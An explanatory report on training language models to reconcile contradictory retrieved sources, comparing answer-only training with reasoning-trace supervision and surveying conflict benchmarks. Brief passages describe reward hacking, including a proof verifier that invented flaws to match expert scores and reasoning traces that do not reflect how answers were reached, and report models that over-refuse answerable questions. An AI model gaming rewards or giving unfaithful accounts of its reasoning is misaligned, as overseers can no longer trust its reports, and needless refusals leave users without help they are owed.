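# Training language models to reconcile contradictory sources with explicit reasoning traces

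## What a model faces when its sources disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using documents that a search system has just fetched, as well as its own memory. The method exists because a model's memory stops growing when its training ends. A model trained in 2025, for example, has no record of a moon that astronomers announced in 2026. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that work this way. But a search often returns documents that contradict one another, and the model then has to produce a single answer even though the documents support several.

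Developers can train a model to handle conflicting sources in two broad ways. They can train it only on correct answers, without training it on what to write before the answer. Or they can also train it on reasoning traces, which are texts before the answer that assess each document, identify the disagreement and explain how to settle it. Traces take more work to produce and check, and whether they are worth that work depends partly on the kinds of disagreement the model will face.

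### From a question to five snippets

Along with the question, the model receives snippets, which are passages from the retrieved documents. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) selected snippets in a fairly typical way. For most of their questions, they took the top ten Google Search results, downloaded the full text of each page and cut it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small model turned the question and each window into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the windows whose numbers best matched the question's became the snippets. This procedure doesn't test whether a passage is true or current, so a page with last year's figure can match the question as well as a page with this year's.

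Suppose a search for "How many confirmed moons does Saturn have?" returns five snippets, all from real pages. One is from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, where *Six Moons of Saturn* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2026) gives the official count of 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026. Another is from O'Callaghan's March 2025 news report for the New York Times, *Saturn gains 128 new moons, bringing its total to 274*. A third is from a copy of that report, which the Oman Observer (2025) reprinted under the same headline. EarthSky's *Saturn's moon count grows by 62 to 145 satellites* dates from May 2023.

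The last snippet is about the wrong planet. It comes from *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances*, a catalogue of all the planets' moons kept by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A passage taken from near the top of that page includes Jupiter's total of 115 moons but ends long before the entries for Saturn.

| Snippet | Page | Date | Number of moons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | Nemiroff and Bonnell | 11 August 2026 | 293 |
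| News report | O'Callaghan | 11 March 2025 | 274 |
| Copy | Oman Observer | 22 March 2025 | 274 |
| Old article | EarthSky | May 2023 | 145 |
| Jupiter snippet | JPL | undated | 115, for Jupiter |

The right answer is 293. The German Aerospace Center's page *Saturn's moons and rings* still gave that figure at its last update, on 27 October 2026.

### Why the snippets disagree

The three counts of Saturn's moons differ because they date from different times, and astronomers keep finding more moons. The Minor Planet Center's *Newsletter* (2023) put the total at 146 on 1 June 2023, so the EarthSky article was one moon short within weeks of publication. The total reached 274 in March 2025, 285 a year later, and 293 by June 2026. *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn* gives the figure of 285.

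Neither official pages nor new ones can be relied on to have the latest figure. NASA's *Saturn Moons* gives 274, and another NASA page, *Saturn Moons Facts*, gives 146. Space Daily's *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons* (2026) was out of date when it appeared on 7 August 2026. The German page has the right number but ranks Saturn behind Jupiter in the sentence before it. That ranking is probably left over from an earlier version, so a single snippet can contain statements of different ages under one date.

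Sources can also disagree for reasons unrelated to age, such as factual errors or differences of opinion. Cattan and colleagues asked when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. One page wrongly gave 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode, though the first episode had aired on 4 April. Pages also differ on whether unlimited vacation is good for employees, but that is a matter of opinion, so checking them cannot identify one correct page.

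Sources sometimes seem to disagree because they answer different questions. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts that Google displays gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of separate divisions and the release of the first cars. Much of the contradiction came from cutting the text too short, so Cattan and colleagues took their snippets from the full pages instead.

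Misinformation was the rarest cause of conflict in the researchers' data. Expert annotators found some kind of conflict among the search results for 297 of 458 questions, and they traced only five of those to misinformation. The researchers suggest that search engines push the worst pages out of the top ten. They had picked questions likely to provoke disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary searches return conflicting results. Still, a model that assumed every disagreement meant one page was false would go wrong on most of this set. In most cases it needed to notice a date, report a debate or combine compatible answers.

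### Why counting votes fails

Copying distorts a disagreement by making the copied answer look better supported than it is. Suppose a system picks the number that appears in the most snippets. The news report and its copy both give 274, while 293, 145 and Jupiter's 115 appear once each. The system returns 274, which was right for about a year but has been wrong since March 2026.

The second vote for 274 adds no information, because the Oman Observer's page credits the New York Times in its last line. Both pages therefore share one evidence root, the original source of the claim. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) also ran the story under the same headline. If the search had returned that page too, 274 would have beaten 293 by three votes to one on the same evidence.

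Merging the pages that share a root removes the false majority but does not produce the answer. With Jupiter set aside, 293, 274 and 145 have one root each, and only the dates break the tie. Deciding how far back to trace a root also takes some judgement. NASA's page with 274 was not copied from O'Callaghan's article, but both depend on the same 128 discoveries announced in March 2025. Counting them as two independent sources would give the outdated number a majority again.

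Copied support is common in working systems. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, and found that 33.2% cited several web addresses that led back to the same root. All 256 answers had already passed an automatic check of the final answer, so the figure measures how often an accepted answer has less independent support than its citations suggest. The data don't show how often copies lead a system to a wrong answer, as they do in the Saturn vote.

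### Conflict with what the model remembers

Snippets can contradict model memory as well as each other. Model memory is what the model learned in earlier training and can state without any document. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names updated information as a prevalent cause of this conflict, because the world changed after the model's training ended. Researchers usually add a third type, conflict within memory, where a model gives different answers when the same question is reworded. *MillStone* (2025), a paper on how open-minded language models are, credits this three-part division to a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it too.

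Training a model to reconcile sources mainly concerns conflicts between snippets of supplied text, which have received less attention. According to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), most earlier work studied conflicts between a model's memory and the text it was given.

A model's memory also affects how it weighs sources, though. *MillStone* summarizes experiments by Su and colleagues (2024), who used 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence and found that models readily accept outside evidence but prefer evidence that fits what they already remember. A model whose training text ends in late 2025 has probably learned that Saturn has 274 moons. If that preference applies to the Saturn question, memory gives 274 extra weight, and inspecting the snippets would not reveal that influence.

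The order of the snippets can also matter. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested seven models on conflicts within the supplied text and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence. Su and colleagues found that larger models favour later evidence. The two studies used different models and data, so neither result is safe to generalise. With either bias, shuffling the same five snippets could change the number of moons in the answer, whereas a sound method of weighing evidence would give the same answer in any order.

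### The training methods, with Saturn as the case

An untuned model is a model as its developer released it. The methods below all start from one and train it further.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token. A developer pairs the Saturn question and its five snippets with a written output that ends in 293, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that output. Larger models often write the examples. To train a small model to judge how well answers use their sources, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model 17,477 prompts and kept the 14,876 responses that were in usable form and reached the known correct conclusion.

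In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs instead of copying a given text. A scoring rule rates these outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model answers 274 on one attempt and 293 on another, and the rule scores 293 higher, the model becomes more likely to answer 293.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same question and compares each score with the group's average. In the standard version, an output's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight outputs give the correct answer, 293, and score 1, while the other six give 274 and score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct output then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct outputs more likely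 and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight give 274, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the scores.

A separate choice is whether to score the final answer or the reasoning. An outcome reward gives 1 for 293 and 0 for any other answer, however the model reached it. A process reward might give credit for setting aside the Jupiter snippet, recognizing that the Oman Observer page is a copy, and preferring the most recent count. These steps are harder to score than a number because someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning about the five snippets, and then a person or another model has to recognize it.

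Answer-only training targets or rewards only the final answer. With supervised fine-tuning, the example output is just "293". With reinforcement learning, the only reward is an outcome reward. The model may still write pages of reasoning about Saturn before it answers, but that reasoning isn't scored.

Trace supervision also trains the reasoning. Either the example output works through the five snippets before reaching 293, or developers add a process reward to the outcome reward. Developers can combine trace supervision with outcome-only supervision in one project. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on the larger model's complete responses, including the reasoning, and later used reinforcement learning that scored only the conclusion and the format.

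The Saturn question also shows that a correct answer can reveal little about how a model reached it. The right number, 293, happens to be the largest of the five, so answer-only training would fully reward a model that always picks the largest number. That model would then fail on a question such as how many planets the Solar System has, because the official count fell from nine to eight in 2006.

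## Why supervise the reasoning and not only the answer

The case for supervising the reasoning starts with models that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. A model may pick 293 because it is the largest number, when it should pick it for its date. Trace supervision can correct this because the example output includes the right reason, whereas answer-only training gives only the answer, which the model already has. The case against is that good traces are expensive to produce, and a capable model may reason well about its sources without them.

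### What each loss teaches

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how unlikely the model finds the target text, and training lowers it. Write q for the question, D for the snippets, z for the trace and y for the answer. The answer-only loss is

−log p(y | q, D)

and the trace loss is

−log p(z | q, D) − log p(y | q, D, z).

If the model gives "293" a probability of 0.2, the answer-only loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Any change that makes "293" more likely lowers this loss, whatever the reason.

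The first term of the trace loss trains the model to write the assessment that the JPL passage is about Jupiter, the Oman Observer page is a reprint, and 293 has the latest date. The second term trains it to give the answer that the assessment supports. The second term is usually small, because the answer is easy to predict once the trace has identified 293 as the latest count. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.98, the term is only 0.02. Most of the learning therefore comes from the first term.

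Neither term trains p(y | q, D), the model's ability to answer straight from the snippets. This matters if a developer later turns the trace off to save time.

### Telling two rules apart

Suppose a developer has 100 training questions and wants the model to follow the newest reliable source. The model might instead learn to follow the majority of sources. Both rules give the same answer to 80 of the questions, so only the other 20 answers distinguish the rules. A trace can show the intended rule in all 100, because it can cite the date of the chosen snippet even when the majority agrees with that snippet.

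Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, developed a theory of this advantage (CoT stands for chain of thought, a common name for a reasoning trace). For any two rules, they measure the information in one training example as

I = −log P(both rules produce the same trace and the same answer),

where P is a probability over questions. With answers alone, the two rules match with probability 0.8, so I is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The wrong rule fits m random examples with probability 0.8 to the power m, and it takes 14 examples to push that below 5%. Now add rather vague traces, which read the same under both rules for half of the 80 questions. The rules then match with probability 0.4, I rises to 0.92, and four examples are enough. If every trace reveals the rule, I is infinite and a single example settles the matter.

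100 answers would be plenty to choose between two candidate rules, but a language model can fit its training data in many ways, and some wrong rules fail only on rare questions. If the training set contains no question on which most of the sources are out of date, I is zero for answers alone, and adding more answers of the same kind won't help.

The theory also shows when traces are useless or harmful. Traces unrelated to the answer add no information, so a stock sentence about weighing sources carefully teaches the model nothing about which source to prefer. Traces can be harmful when the model can learn the answers but not the traces. Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which some rule gets every answer right but no available rule reproduces any of the traces, so fitting the traces guarantees nothing. Something similar could happen if an annotator rejected a page because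 of facts found in neither the snippets nor the model's memory. The model would then learn to write confident rejections without grounds.

### Conflict types, faulty steps and readers

Traces are also useful for conflicting sources in particular, because the right response depends on the type of conflict. For example, a model should replace an outdated count of a planet's moons but report both sides of a debate about unlimited vacation. With a trace, the model can identify the type of conflict before it chooses a response.

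Some evidence for this comes from *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that sorts disagreements into factual, temporal and opinion conflicts and handles each type differently. Its language model received no further training. Without the type labels, the system treated every conflict as factual, and the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The researchers built this 500-question test by inserting conflicts artificially, so the loss might be different on natural ones.

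A trace can also show where an error occurred. If a model answers 274, the answer alone does not reveal whether it ignored the dates or counted the reprint as a second source. A developer would fix those two faults with different training examples.

Finally, a reader can check a trace against the snippets. If the trace gives a snippet's date as the reason for choosing 293, the reader can look up that date. This helps only to the extent that the trace reflects what produced the answer, and a model can write a plausible trace that had no effect on the answer.

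### Two accounts of how a trace helps

A trace might improve a model in two ways. It might provide a richer training signal, which changes what the model learns about sources. Or it might let the model do some of the computation before answering, by writing out the five dates and then using them to pick a number.

Leaving out the trace at test time can show whether traces help as a training signal or as computation. If they help as a training signal, a model trained on them should keep most of its advantage when it answers directly. If they help as computation, the advantage should disappear, and the model might even do worse than one trained only on answers, which has practised answering directly. The computation account also predicts that an untuned model will improve when prompted to reason first.

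An early experiment favoured the training signal. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, to write rationales for training questions. It then trained 220-million-parameter T5 models on two separate tasks, giving the answer and writing the rationale, with a prefix to indicate which task to do. The loss was −log p(y | q) − λ log p(z | q), where λ sets the weight of the rationale. There were no retrieved snippets. Unlike the trace loss above, this loss trains the direct answer, and the models wrote no rationale at test time.

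| Training of the small model | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale, then answer, as one text | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Answer and rationale as separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Scores are the percentage of correct answers. In the first two tests, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. CQA tests common sense, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic problems. Separate training scored highest on all four, by six points on ANLI, though the models did no extra computation before answering. Training on the rationale and answer as one text (the trace loss) barely raised scores and sometimes lowered them.

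Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, ran a more direct test on newer models and five Chinese tasks, including reading comprehension. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 73.4% after training on answers alone. Training on both answers and rationales, with separate losses, raised the average to 77.0% when the model answered directly. Having the same trained model write a rationale before answering lowered its average to 65.5%.

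The researchers offer an explanation for each half of the result. They say the usual loss averages over all tokens, so a long rationale outweighs a short answer unless the loss is averaged separately for each. They also say small models tend to over-analyse the text, which gives them more chances to misread it. Larger models did better when they reasoned first. An untuned model with seven billion parameters, for example, scored 64.1% with a written rationale and 62.9% without one. Most ways of training on rationales did worse than answer-only training on tasks the models had trained on, but adding rationales improved results on tasks they had not seen.

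The balance also depends on the task. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) compares training with and without traces on scientific arguments. Claim detection scored 93.5% with traces and much lower without them, while evidence classification hardly changed. Reconciling snippets probably involves both kinds of work. Noticing that a passage is about Jupiter is simple reading, but merging copies and then comparing dates takes several steps.

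Existing theory gives little help in choosing between the accounts. According to *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), most theoretical work has studied how reasoning helps at test time rather than how training on traces affects models.

### From step labels to answer rewards, and back

The same question arose in reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics, as a choice between process and outcome supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. One version of their model learned from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate human solutions. They got similar shares of the answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters found mistakes in the reasoning behind 19.8% of the first model's correct answers and 11.4% of the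 second's. These two estimates are noisy and their ranges overlap widely, but the broader pattern in the study was also that good reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward that imitated such feedback.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger benefit on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels to pick the best of many solutions written by a fixed generator. On 234 recent science and mathematics questions, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Step labels show where the mistake in a wrong solution is, while a final-answer label shows only that there is one. The researchers did not use either reward model to train the generator, so the result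 concerns judging solutions rather than learning to write them.

The case for step labels weakened sharply in 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO, giving it no example traces beforehand and rewarding only correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human traces would have limited the model to human ways of reasoning. The researchers also avoided learned rewards for reasoning because models find ways to score well on them without reasoning better.

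But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers therefore brought back some trace supervision for the finished model, R1. They added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though the reward slightly lowered performance.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The method finds step rewards whose sums match the known totals, then trains on them. The factor can still be large, because in the paper's main bound the data needed to reach a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps.

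The proof also assumes that the training attempts cover the steps a good model would take. If a model never compares dates in any of its attempts at the Saturn question, an outcome reward cannot reinforce that step. And the theorem is about how much reward a model earns, but two models can earn the same reward while reaching 293 from different evidence.

DeepSeek's researchers soon returned to judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noted that a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning and that a proof has no final number to check. They trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs.

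The proof verifier's reward at first depended only on matching expert scores, so the verifier could give a bad proof the correct low score while inventing the flaws. A second check on whether the flaws were real closed this loophole. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by that check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. A model that judges snippets could likewise correctly reject a page for a made-up reason.

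Work from 2026 treats supervising reasoning steps and supervising final answers as complementary. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step rewards give feedback where outcome rewards are sparse, but that the models supplying them are biased and can be exploited. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained only on outcomes was almost as good at choosing the best of several responses, but did 9.6% worse on a test of finding errors within them. Using both step and outcome labels worked best.

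Outcome rewards can also teach models to do some checking of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for predicting whether a solution was correct became better at judging its steps. The explanation relies on faulty steps leading to wrong outcomes. When sources conflict, they often don't, because a model can miss the reprint and still answer 293. For systems that search as well as answer, *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) proposes separate rewards for the search query, the extracted evidence and the answer.

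### The case against training on traces

A conflict between sources rarely has one correct explanation. One annotator might begin with the dates, another might first discard the Jupiter snippet, and a third might start by merging the copies. Minimizing −log p(z | q, D) trains the model to reproduce whichever explanation the annotator wrote. If the model spreads its probability evenly over four equally good traces, the loss on each is still −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Much of the training effort can go into imitating that annotator's order and wording. Rewarding any sound trace avoids this problem but requires a reliable judge of soundness.

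Traces also take a lot of work to write and check. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step labels for school arithmetic because the problems were ambiguous or the annotators often disagreed with the others. People would probably disagree more about which of two news reports deserves trust. A larger model can write traces with less human work, but their usefulness depends on which model writes them. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced PaLM with a 20-billion-parameter model as the trace writer, the trained model's score on ANLI fell from 49.58 to 48.15, still well above the score from answer-only training.

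If the trained model writes a trace before every answer, every user has to wait and pay for it, including the many who ask questions on which the sources agree. Researchers have also repeatedly found that longer reasoning can lower performance, which they call overthinking.

The most serious objection is that prompting may produce the reasoning without training. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used only prompts. The model first writes a passage about the question from memory. It then sorts this text and the retrieved passages into groups that agree, sets aside irrelevant passages and proposes an answer from each group. Finally, it picks the most reliable answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy over four sets of questions rose from 55.5% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation to 61.7%, for less than 5% extra cost. When memory and retrieval disagreed and one of them was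 right, the method chose the right one about 80% of the time.

Astute RAG compares the groups by their sources, how often a claim appears and how thorough the information is. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) adds the model's own confidence. Neither considers dates, which may be a weakness on the Saturn question. A model that remembers 274 would add a third passage to the two that already give that number.

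ConflictRAG retrieves five documents and compares them in pairs. A small classifier labels each of the ten pairs and passes uncertain ones to the language model, GPT-4o-mini. For a temporal conflict, the system prefers the most recently dated source, and for a clash of opinions it presents every view. The classifier needed 3,000 labelled pairs, but GPT-4o-mini had no extra training. On ConflictQA, a set of questions with contradictory evidence, the pipeline answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

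A single prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to identify, classify and resolve the conflicts achieved most of that gain, reaching 63.1%. The pipeline's remaining lead of 5.8 points shrinks after accounting for the automatic judge's bias toward neatly formatted answers, which the researchers estimate was worth up to 2.5 points.

Both systems have the model write out its reasoning about the sources, so they are an alternative to training on traces, though they still use traces. Their gains fit the computation account, since neither system fine-tuned its language model. To be worthwhile, trace training therefore has to produce a model that outperforms the same model without that training when given a good prompt, which is harder than outperforming it with a plain prompt.

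Training may help small models most. The prompting method Astute RAG raised the accuracy of Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, from 48.3% to 51.3%, about half of Claude's gain. Its designers warn that the method depends on strong reasoning and instruction-following. Stronger models released since these tests probably follow such prompts better, so fewer models may need the training.

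## Kinds of disagreement and the response each calls for

Developers have to decide what counts as a good response to each type of conflict before they prompt or train a model to reason about its sources.

### Five types and their responses

Cattan and colleagues sort the relationships between snippets into five types, including "no conflict", and each type has a required response. The last column shows how many questions of each type their benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains.

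| Conflict type | Example | Required response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? Pages give "10 April 1912" and "April 1912". | Answer directly, without raising doubts or alternatives | 161 |
| Complementary information | What does CI mean in the police? It can stand for confidential informant or circle inspector. | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
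| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some pages recommend it and others warn against it. | Describe the debate and summarize each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Give the current answer; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives the date of the last episode. | Give the reliable answer and disregard the false one | 5 |

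The annotators distinguished complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could agree with all of them. For example, a question about the "biggest" airport has complementary answers, because King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the world's largest by area and Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. But Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the sausage that led to the hot dog, and these answers conflict because a reader can't accept both.

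The Saturn counts are a case of outdated information. The Jupiter snippet isn't part of the conflict because it doesn't answer the question.

These rules cover the form of a response as well as its facts. In one of the researchers' examples, a model wrote that season 5 of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017, then added that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", citing a page for each date. The first date is right, but the response fails because it also presents the second, wrong date as fact. A reward based only on whether the right date appears would reinforce this response.

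### A scheme with six types

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* introduces ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 examples covering six types of conflict. Misinformation, temporal and inferential conflicts have one correct answer, which the model should find. For perspective, ambiguity and granularity conflicts, the model should give a balanced summary.

Four of the six have rough counterparts in the first scheme. Misinformation appears in both schemes, temporal conflicts correspond to outdated information, and perspective conflicts to conflicting opinions. Ambiguity, where snippets describe different people or things with the same name, is a kind of complementary information. A model asked what Peter Cusack is known for should cover both the musician and the rugby league player.

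Temporal conflicts show that "prefer the newest source" is too simple a rule. Each snippet is true of its own time, and the question may be about a particular year. If someone asks how many confirmed moons Saturn had in April 2025, the right answer is 274, but a model that always follows the newest snippet will answer 293.

Inferential conflicts match none of the five types, because they appear only when the reader combines several snippets. One example asks whether Miroslav Venhoda, a Czech choral conductor, loved music. He published a book on studying Gregorian chant, and according to one snippet, people who write such books are often enthusiastic about music. According to another, a scholar may study chant for historical or religious reasons. The snippets don't directly contradict each other, but they lead to different conclusions, so the correct answer is "uncertain".

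The two schemes differ on granularity. For Cattan and colleagues, "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" do not conflict, and the model should just give the date. In ContextConflict, compatible answers at different levels of detail are a granularity conflict, and the response should include both levels and explain that they are compatible.

The direct answer is better for the Titanic question, because readers already know that 10 April is in April. The explanation is more useful in medicine. Some ContextConflict examples pair two correct diagnoses, such as a broad syndrome and the specific infection causing it, which a patient could easily mistake for a disagreement. A developer who combined the two datasets without relabelling them would teach a model two different responses to the same situation.

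### When to refuse

A model should refuse when the snippets do not support any answer. If the search had returned only the Jupiter passage, the model should say that the sources give no count for Saturn. Disagreement alone is not a reason to refuse. All five responses required above are answers, though sometimes the answer describes a debate. A model that refused whenever its sources disagreed would refuse the Saturn question even though the snippets include the official count.

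CONFLICTS does not test abstention, because Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 questions for which the search found nothing relevant. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels its conflict questions by whether a responsible response would answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, allow more refusals. They started with questions that models could answer and used language models to introduce one of six defects:

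- an ambiguity
- a contradiction
- a missing fact
- a false premise in the question
- a mismatch between the detail requested and the detail available
- a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts cannot supply

Each defect, including contradiction, can be mild, moderate, or severe. The model should still answer when the defect is mild, and refuse otherwise. For example, if a text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, the contradiction is clear, so the model should refuse and name it.

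When two sources give different revenue figures for a company, reporting both seems better for a human reader than refusing to answer. The reader learns the company's rough size and can look for the original accounts. Refusal makes more sense when a program will copy the answer into a database with room for only one number.

The researchers tested more than 30 models and counted a refusal as correct only if the model also named the right defect. On 1,600 questions with a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with 73.0% of refusals correct. On 1,506 questions with several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-document questions, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. In general, models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones.

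Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 extra tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. Training made more difference for OLMo 2, an open model. Versions trained with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, refused more accurately than versions with only supervised fine-tuning. At seven billion parameters, their refusal accuracy was 3.4 times as high. But accuracy was very low before this training, and even the largest version reached only 19.3% after it.

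### What models do without special training

Cattan and colleagues tested whether information about the conflict type improves models' responses. They compared a plain prompt with one that had the model predict the type and then answer in a second step, one that asked for both in a single step, and one that supplied the correct type. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last with and without extended thinking.

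Between 59.4% and 68.3% of responses to the plain prompt took the required form. Supplying the correct type of disagreement raised this by an average of 24 percentage points but barely changed the share of responses containing the right answer, so it mainly improved how the models presented facts they were already finding.

Predicting the conflict type in a separate step gained only 9 points, partly because the predictions were often wrong. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the type correctly 65.3% of the time. Naming the conflict type in a trace will therefore help much more if training also makes the label more accurate.

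The benefit varied by type. These are the percentages of responses in the required form from Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking:

| Conflict type | Plain prompt | Type predicted first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

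Most of the gain from predicting the type came from debates, where the model had tended to give only one side or favour it heavily. When there was no conflict, predicting a type made the responses slightly worse. Supplying the correct type helped least with outdated information and misinformation, probably because the model still had to determine which source was reliable. A language model scored the responses, and its scores matched those of human judges on 89% of a sample of 100.

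ContextConflict tests newer models: GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Llama 3.1. GPT-5 did best on temporal conflicts (68.0% correct) and misinformation (61.5%). Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest score on inferential conflicts, but it was only 44.3%.

The researchers estimated how much each snippet contributed to a summary by removing different combinations of snippets and measuring how much this lowered the probability that a small language model assigned to the summary. They then scored how unevenly the contributions were spread, from 0 for perfectly even to 100 for a summary that drew on a single snippet. GPT-5 had the most even spread on perspective conflicts, with a score of 29.8. GPT-OSS-20B scored 34.5 on the same task although the snippets supported 92.5% of its claims, which shows that a summary can be well grounded and still lean towards one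 side.

The misinformation results are harder to interpret. One question is whether activating the enzyme AMPK reduces established lung fibrosis in mice. A genuine research finding indicates that it does, and two fabricated snippets in the same scientific style indicate that it doesn't. Nothing in the text reveals which are fabricated, so a model can find the expected answer only from memory or by luck. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a lack of evidence rather than poor reasoning.

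The same doubt applies to ConflictQA, a benchmark that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. Wang and colleagues tested their pipeline on a different dataset of the same name, in which outside evidence contradicts model memory. In the new benchmark, passages of text conflict with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short triples such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". The researchers fabricated evidence for one of the two sources and told the models that the evidence might conflict.

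All 12 models did much worse with conflicting evidence. On questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answers 87.3% of the time when the sources agreed. This fell to 51.9% when the text was false and to 32.1% when the triples were false. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false, but had mixed results when the text was false. The models often relied on the text because it was more detailed, even though the detail was invented.

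The researchers also tried a two-stage prompt, in which the model lists every candidate answer with an explanation and then chooses among them. Listing the answers does not give the model a basis for choosing the true one, and the results were mixed. On the questions that either source could answer, GPT-4o's exact matches rose from 32.7% to 43.1% when the triples were false, but fell from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false.

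The choice of score also affects how accurate a model appears. In one case, a false passage put Nixon's death in Los Angeles, and GPT-4o answered with both that city and the correct one. That answer scores zero under exact matching but 0.67 under F1, the harmonic mean of the share of given answers that are right (1/2) and the share of right answers given (1). When the triples were false, GPT-4o scored 54.4% on F1 and 32.7% on exact matching, so many responses that exact matching marked wrong probably included the right answer.

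ConfRAG tests whether models can organize a disagreement rather than settle it. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 questions for it, with an average of 9.58 web documents each (*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*). One question is whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. The documents explicitly contradict one another for 57.2% of the questions. Ordinary searches would probably produce fewer contradictions, because the researchers selected controversial topics.

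For each question, each model received five documents and a count of the different answers in them. It had to group the documents by answer, state each answer and list the reasons. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the seven models at grouping, with 0.47 out of 1, while human volunteers scored 0.69. The other models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

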